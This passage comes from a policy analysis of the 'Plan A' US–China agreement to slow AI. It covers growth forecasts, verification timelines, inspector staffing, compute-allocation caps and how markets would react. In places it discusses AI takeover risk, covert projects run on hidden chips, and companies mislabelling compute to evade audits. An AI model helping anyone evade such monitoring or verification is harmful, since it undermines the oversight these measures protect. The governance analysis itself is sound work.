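Growth in 2030 is 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent in the three scenarios. For comparison, broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). The paper also criticises economists for asking how AI will raise productivity but rarely asking what people will want the extra production for.

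In the extreme scenario, growth reaches double digits without a rapid advance in robotics. But that growth requires AI to spread through offices within four years, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any of the scenarios. They stop at 2030 largely because they left robots out, so their model can't be used to test Plan A's figure for 2032, which depends on tens of millions of robots.

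GATE gives much higher growth rates. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE's default version can produce growth above 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and above 30 percent when it has automated 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho then tried more cautious assumptions: AI companies capture less of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI can take over, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With these changes, growth at 40 percent automation was still 12 percent a year, similar to the best years of the fast-growing East Asian economies.

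Some of GATE's other results are hard to believe. The default version predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely, and it implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of new technology, which would reduce growth, and general productivity improvements, which would raise it. Ege Erdil, who led the work, said he did not expect US growth of 30 percent a year over the next decade. GATE is weaker evidence for any particular date than for the idea that bottlenecks may matter less than economists think.

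Most economists remain unconvinced that growth will be that fast. In a survey published as National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046, economists and AI experts predicted major progress in AI but growth close to today's. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the main results. If AI improved extremely rapidly by 2030, respondents expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, only about one percentage point above the 2.4 percent of 2025. They also expected about 10 million fewer people to have jobs in that case. Imas, however, said in the podcast debate that individual forecasts by economists like him are "not necessarily very useful".

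| Source | Annual growth | Date | Measure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 50% | 2032 | Real output | The US and China limit AI, chips and robots |
| Plan A | A little over 80% | 2033–2039 | US output | The same |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | Output in rich countries | Very capable AI that spreads slowly; a baseline, not a forecast |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 2030 | US output | AI affects little work |
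| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | 2030 | US output | AI does 12% of the work in the model |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | 2030 | US output | AI does almost half of cognitive work |
| GATE, default version | Above 30% | When AI has automated 50–70% of tasks | World output | Very large investment in AI |
| GATE, cautious version | 12% | When AI has automated 40% of tasks | World output | Lower investment; workers can't change tasks |
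| Survey, main forecast | Close to today's | Up to 2050 | US output | The AI progress that respondents expect |
| Survey, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | By 2050 | US output | Extremely rapid progress by 2030 |

Plan A's forecast is the only one in the table that assumes governments slow AI, yet its figures are the highest. One reason is that Plan A's limits still allow the number of robots to quadruple every year.

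More argument may not bring the two camps together. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) and 80 AI experts. The median superforecaster gave a 5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave 25 percent. After months of debate, with rewards for understanding the other side, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' had not changed. Later, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the same disagreement and did not converge either. Asterisk attributes this to weak arguments on both sides, which leave people with the beliefs they started with.

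### What the data show so far

Companies are spending heavily on AI, but it has added little to economic growth so far. In May 2026, Bank of America's economists put the effect at 0.1 percent, compared with global growth of 3.5 percent, according to Fortune (2026). They also thought the eventual productivity boom could be ten times the effect seen so far.

Official statistics measure AI badly. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that they can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count the enormous spending on equipment, and can understate its wider benefits to productivity. Companies often record the cost of training a model as an expense rather than an investment. The problem could get worse. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) argues that technology could in principle advance many times faster without much change in measured growth.

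Even perfect statistics for 2026 would be little help in predicting 2032. If AI now adds 0.1 percentage points to growth and its contribution doubles every year, it will add 6.4 points in 2032; if its contribution grows by 50% a year, it will add 1.1. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027. Better early evidence would be the share of work that companies have handed over to AI, or how quickly factories can make robots, because the optimists and the sceptics disagree about both.

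### What depends on growth

If the sceptics are right, Plan A loses most of its dividend. At 4.5 percent growth, the US economy would produce about $42 trillion in 2032. The first dividend, $45,000 for each adult, would cost $12 trillion, or 29 percent of that output, far more than the federal government now collects in taxes. The $1 million dividend of 2035 would cost more than five times the country's output. Permits would also bring in less money, because companies would want fewer robots. If permits raised 2 percent of output, each adult would get about $3,100.

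A smaller dividend would matter less if most people kept their jobs. It would be a harder problem if AI displaced many office workers without making the country much richer, because governments would then have to support those workers from ordinary taxes.

The plan would also have less to offer its opponents. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, lists the Trump administration first among the groups that oppose an AI slowdown, because it fears slower economic growth. Plan A's answer is that people can become enormously rich even with the limits. Without that prospect, its supporters would have to persuade governments mainly through fear of AI. The payments to other countries would be a particular problem. They average $1,200 a year for each of 4 billion adults, or $4.8 trillion in total. That is more than a tenth of US output in the slow-growth case, and it is hard to imagine American voters agreeing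 to it.

A slowdown would cost the economy less, however, if AI added less to growth. If the slowdown reduced growth from 5 to 4 percent a year, the economy after ten years would be 9 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. If it reduced growth from 100 to 85 percent, the economy would be less than half as large. Slow growth would also remove much of the need for monitored economic zones and robot permits, since neither country could quickly outgrow the other. But both would have less to lose if the deal collapsed, and Kokotajlo counts on rising wealth to hold it together.

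The chip count, the inspections of data centres and the capability ceiling don't depend on growth, and slow growth would probably make them easier. If the world's stock of AI chips only doubled each year after 2029, it would reach 9 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, compared with 60 billion in the scenario. A leak of 0.01 percent would then put 900,000 H100-equivalents outside the monitored data centres instead of six million. Consumer hardware would also spread more slowly, which would postpone the need to regulate it.

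The danger after a collapse would also be smaller. If compute doubled each year, companies would have 8 times as much in 2033 as in 2030, not the 100 times expected under Plan A. By Davidson's method, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 12 weeks in 2033, compared with two weeks under Plan A's figures.

These advantages depend on the supply of chips growing slowly, and it could still grow quickly in a slow-growing economy. In 2026, companies are buying chips rapidly although AI has so far added little to economic growth. If chip production did slow, regulators would also have less spare compute to use for safer but less efficient AI designs. They would have to raise the ceiling more slowly or rely more on better algorithms, which a covert project could copy.

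### Dangerous AI in a slowly growing economy

Slow growth would not show that AI was safe. AI research employs few people, so automating it would hardly affect national output. If companies spent $10 billion a year on the researchers who improve their models, that would be about 0.03 percent of US output. If AI did ten times as much of this work, valued at the same rate, the total would still be 0.3 percent, even though the companies might be close to an intelligence explosion.

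The bottlenecks that limit AI's benefits don't limit its dangers in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that these weak links may even make the risks arrive sooner. To make an economy much richer, AI has to improve nearly every part of it, but an attacker needs to break only one. In Jones's example, somebody uses AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This could do serious harm while doctors, builders and regulators still worked at their usual pace.

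Optimists about growth should expect a period like this too. Binder's industrial boom takes several years to speed up, because there are few robots at first. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario without a deal, superintelligence arrives by early 2031, before an industrial boom could have made much progress. A president who waited for high growth as proof that AI was powerful would probably act too late.

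Low growth could have two opposite causes, and national statistics can't easily distinguish them. AI may be too weak to do much useful work, in which case the capability ceiling would sacrifice little and governments could relax the inspections. Or AI may be very capable but held up by slow adoption and a lack of robots, in which case the ceiling is as necessary as in a boom. To tell which is true, regulators would have to test the models directly, especially on hacking, biology and AI research.

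The second case would be politically awkward because voters would see no boom and companies could argue that the warnings had been exaggerated. The temptation to cheat would remain, since the military advantage of a secret superintelligence would not depend on how fast the economy had grown. Governments would have to defend the limits with test results and reports of AI misbehaving, which most voters would find harder to judge than a $45,000 payment.

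## How quickly the plan could be put in place

In the scenario, a new president proposes the deal in 2029, and the two governments have the infrastructure ready in 2030. That is fast for an agreement that puts inspectors in both countries, but it may still be too late, because in November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

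### A calendar for the deal

The deal fully works once inspectors have found nearly all the chips, the owners have put them in licensed buildings, and trained staff are monitoring those buildings with reliable equipment. The table splits this into seven steps. Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that the equipment would take one to two years, and the scenario allows about a year for the chip count. The other durations are assumptions.

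| Step | Shortest | Cautious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | 1 month | 12 months | Assumption |
| Negotiation | 3 months | 20 months | Assumption; the 2015 Iran agreement took about 20 months after an interim deal |
| Readying the equipment | 12 months | 24 months | Alexander's range |
| Fitting it at data centres | 6 months | 12 months | Assumption |
| Counting the chips | 12 months | 24 months | The scenario's year, then double |
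| Moving the last chips found | 3 months | 6 months | Assumption |
| Recruiting 3,000 inspectors and installers | 12 months | 48 months | Assumption; the cautious figure starts from 200 staff and doubles them yearly |

Engineers can develop the monitoring equipment and agencies can recruit staff while the US and China are still negotiating. The two countries can't install the equipment or count each other's chips until they sign an agreement, and they can move the last chips only after inspectors find them.

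On the shortest schedule, the governments sign after 4 months, the count ends in month 16, and the last chips are in place in month 19, a month after installers finish fitting the equipment. On the cautious schedule, the governments sign after 32 months and the whole process takes 62 months, just over five years. Waiting for the signature before paying engineers or hiring anyone would add 3 months to the shortest schedule, for a total of 22, and 18 months to the cautious one, for a total of 80.

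Starting in January 2029, the shortest schedule would finish in the summer of 2030 and the cautious one in early 2034. The scenario's date of 2030 is possible but leaves almost no room for delay.

A halt on training could begin much earlier, on the day the two governments sign (month 4 or month 32), because the largest data centres are easy to find and each government can order its own companies to stop. Until the other steps were complete, though, each side would have only a rough idea of what the other was doing.

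Moving chips could take longer than the table allows. If inspectors could license nine tenths of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents in place, the other 20 million would need up to 14 gigawatts of power at their new sites, about the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. Nobody could build that much generating capacity in six months, so the table assumes that owners are allowed to leave relocated chips switched off until power is available.

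### How ready the equipment is

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that specialists mostly agree on a minimum viable product, the simplest version that would be useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If that means five people for four months, each on $300,000 a year, labor would cost $500,000, with parts extra.

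Making the equipment work everywhere is a much bigger job than Amodo's pilot, which covers a single rack. The scenario's world stock of chips in 2029 would fill more than a million racks if each rack held the equivalent of 180 H100s, roughly what Nvidia's 72-chip racks provide. Installers could start at the edge of each data centre, where there are far fewer cables. Cankaya estimates the initial cost of taps there at less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. He expects that taps on the traffic inside a data centre would need to be phased in.

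A comment under *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests checking inference first, and auditing finished models until inspectors can verify training. This suits Plan A's first year, when nobody is supposed to be training models. It would be riskier once training resumed, because an audit of a finished model finds a violation only after the dangerous model exists.

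If the equipment took the full five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues considered, the cautious schedule would grow from 62 months to 72. A more pessimistic commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement says nuclear negotiators needed roughly two decades to arrive at serious verification, even though the weapons hardly changed in that time.

### The forecast of November 2026

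The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), made only a small further change.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) greatly shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

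Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November.

They then estimated the date in several ways:

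| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend AI's growing effect on software research as models improve | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

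The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on the same METR estimate or on data from one company. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If it were 1.3-fold and AI caused the same share of it, the effect of AI would be about 1.2-fold, as one of the forecasts assumes for May 2026, and there would be little sign of a sudden change since spring. The post was also published quickly and says it may contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusion.

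Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

### What this does to the plan

In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. Larsen thinks things look very good with that timing, and even better with an earlier start, but covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins once coding is automated. An AI that can replace a company's whole research staff can presumably also do its coding. If such an AI arrives at the end of 2027, the deal would have to begin by now, the end of 2026, to match the scenario's timing.

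A late start is dangerous because a covert project would then have less work left to do. By the earlier calculation, a project with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents needs about 14 years to do what unrestrained companies would do in one, and a project with 1.5 million needs about 8. If less work remains when the plan starts, those times shrink proportionally.

| Time from superintelligence, in an open race, when the deal begins | Covert project with 500,000 | Covert project with 1.5 million |
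|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 years | 8 years |
| 6 months | 7 years | 4 years |
| 3 months | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| 1 month | 14 months | 8 months |

If the deal began three months before superintelligence, a halt lasting until 2040 would give even the smaller project several times as long as it needed. These figures also assume the project starts with models as good as the leading companies'. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training methods for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the weights.

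Under an earlier deal, inspectors would have fewer chips to count, but they would need to be more thorough because smuggled chips would make up a larger share of the total. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. If the stock grows steadily from there to the scenario's 200 million at the start of 2029, it is about 46 million now. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is 1.4 percent of 46 million but only 0.3 percent of 200 million, even if smugglers have sold nothing since 2025.

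If the forecast is right, the decision falls to the current president, who has to make it within months. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined a president deciding in 2028 or 2029. If work began in January 2027, the shortest schedule would lead to a signing and a halt by the end of April 2027, and a working system by the end of July 2028. The cautious schedule would lead to a signing in August 2029. Only the signing and halt on the shortest schedule would come before the end of 2027.

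Lifland and colleagues therefore say that the whole industry would ideally pause first and an international agreement would follow, which reverses the order in the scenario.

### Buying a year by moving compute

A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026), who also helped write Plan A, proposed a milder first step in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would cap the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its compute for that purpose and 19 percent for serving customers. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They consider this too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to set up Plan A or a halt.

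The estimate is consistent with the model of AI research used earlier. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent leaves researchers with less than a quarter of their former compute. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, they work about half as fast, so a year's progress takes about two years.

Enforcing the cap would require verified compute allocation disclosures. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, depends on these disclosures.

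Classifying the jobs is difficult because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Companies under a cap would also have a strong reason to mislabel their work. In the supplements, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent, and the delay would be about nine months.

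A year's delay would move the deadline from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028. The shortest schedule, which ends in July 2028, would then finish five months before the deadline. The cautious schedule would still finish more than three years after it, and the agreement would be signed eight months too late.

An American cap would not bind China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would slow China anyway, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have worse ones to copy or steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the main American advantage is nine times as much compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. A cap would leave that compute advantage intact if export controls held.

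### Too many steps

A natural objection is that Plan A needs a long series of unlikely steps, all of which must succeed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, had this reaction at first but then qualified it. If each of the seven steps in the calendar had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all seven would succeed would be 21 percent.

The steps are not independent, however. Two governments determined to make a deal could probably fund the engineers, hire the inspectors and open the sales records, while two reluctant ones would fail at most of these. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that both governments become determined, and that each of the other six steps then has a 95 percent chance. The chance that every step succeeds is about 15 percent, the top of the range that Plan A gives. Most of the doubt is then about whether both governments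 become determined, and even making the other six steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 20 percent.

Partial success would also be useful. If inspectors arrived a year late, the training halt could last a year longer. Failing to agree on the halt itself would be much worse.

A commenter on the announcement thinks that arranging a pause even within two years would take "a political miracle". The shortest schedule allows four months. Governments have moved that fast in emergencies, but usually on measures they could impose at home. This is another reason to regulate American companies first, which the president and Congress could do without waiting for China.

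### Finding enough inspectors

Another commenter argues that an agency can't easily more than double its staff in a year. Marsh estimates that retrofitting American data centres would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. An agency that began with 200 people in January 2027 and doubled every year would have 3,200 in January 2031, and half its staff would always have less than a year's experience.

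If the agency started with 1,000 people, it would reach 3,000 in about 19 months. To reach that size in one year, as the shortest schedule assumes, it would need to start with 1,500.

The government could borrow many of the people it needs. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, Washington set up an inspection agency in January 1988, staffed it largely from the armed forces, and sent out its first inspectors that July. For AI, Marsh suggests a reserve corps of specialists and secondments from universities, nonprofits and other departments. He warns that government salaries are low for people with these skills and that rigid management would put them off.

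Borrowing staff works better for monitoring chips than for regulating AI development. A technician can learn to check serial numbers or fit a tap in weeks, but few people can judge whether a new training method is dangerous, and most of them work for the companies the agency would regulate. The chip count and the halt could therefore be ready well before a regulator that can decide when to raise the capability ceiling.

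### The opening halt and the markets

Plan A's first-year halt on training would lower the share prices of AI companies and their suppliers. One commenter expects an initial crash 30 to 50 percent as large as if governments had announced they were dismantling the whole AI chip industry. Investors wouldn't know when training would resume, and he doubts they would like the plan to put data centres in Mongolia, where China could bomb them. Another commenter calls the American economy a leveraged bet on better AI, and thinks a politician who stopped AI from improving might end their own career.

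A halt would lower the value of AI companies partly by delaying their profits and partly by raising the risk that those profits never come. Suppose a company's whole value comes from future profits on better AI, and investors discount those profits by 10 percent a year. If investors were certain the halt would last exactly one year, the company's value would fall by 9 percent. If they instead saw a 15 percent chance that the halt would become permanent and wipe out the profits, it would fall by 23 percent. At a 30 percent chance, it would fall by 36 percent.

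Governments could therefore soften the crash by making the restart credible, for example by publishing the conditions for it on the first day. But a firm date for the restart would conflict with the plan's rule of slowing down whenever safety requires it. Governments could also protect AI companies' current income. Marsh points out that if the only way to prove a data centre isn't training AI models is to unplug it, the companies will lose their main revenue and lobby hard against the deal. Equipment that permits only inference could let them keep serving customers throughout.

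A cap on research compute would be even gentler. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so the company could sell far more of its current product while developing the next one more slowly, though customers might not buy that much at today's prices.

### What could start without a treaty

Marsh's priorities for the next two or three years need no agreement with China:

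- **A chip registry.** Officials could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, to record who owns the AI chips in the United States and where they are. Intelligence agencies could estimate the rest, and the two countries could later compare registers.
- **A retrofit package.** Public money would pay for equipment that restricts a data centre to inference on approved models. Installers would test it on small American sites, and new data centres would have to be ready for quick conversion.
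- **A joint committee of Congress.** A small group from both houses would spend two years investigating a possible intelligence explosion, with its own staff, access to secret information and the power to summon company leaders.

The registry would make it faster to count the chips, and the retrofit package would cut up to two years of engineering work after a deal is signed. Marsh is much less sure about measures that help the United States win an AI race, such as preparing to sabotage foreign data centres. These might push China towards a deal but might also make Washington less interested in one.

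Private donors can pay for some of this. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations developing verification technology. In Rodriguez and Cox's 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggests that AI companies set up divisions to build it. He also proposes a looser compute rule than Larsen and Dean's, which would allot 80 percent of compute to customers and 20 percent to research.

A slowdown has some political support. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and that the company already applies a 14-day version internally. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting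 Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean, which lets opponents attack ideas that its supporters don't hold. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

The two governments could also sign a smaller deal first. Marsh suggests that they share information about their AI progress and let each other verify what happens in their largest data centres, without limiting AI development. Neither side would have to give up much, so the talks could be shorter. He also wants them to start soon, because each year China makes more of its own chips and there are more chips worldwide to find. Such a deal would not slow AI, but inspectors would already be at work when the governments negotiated a halt.
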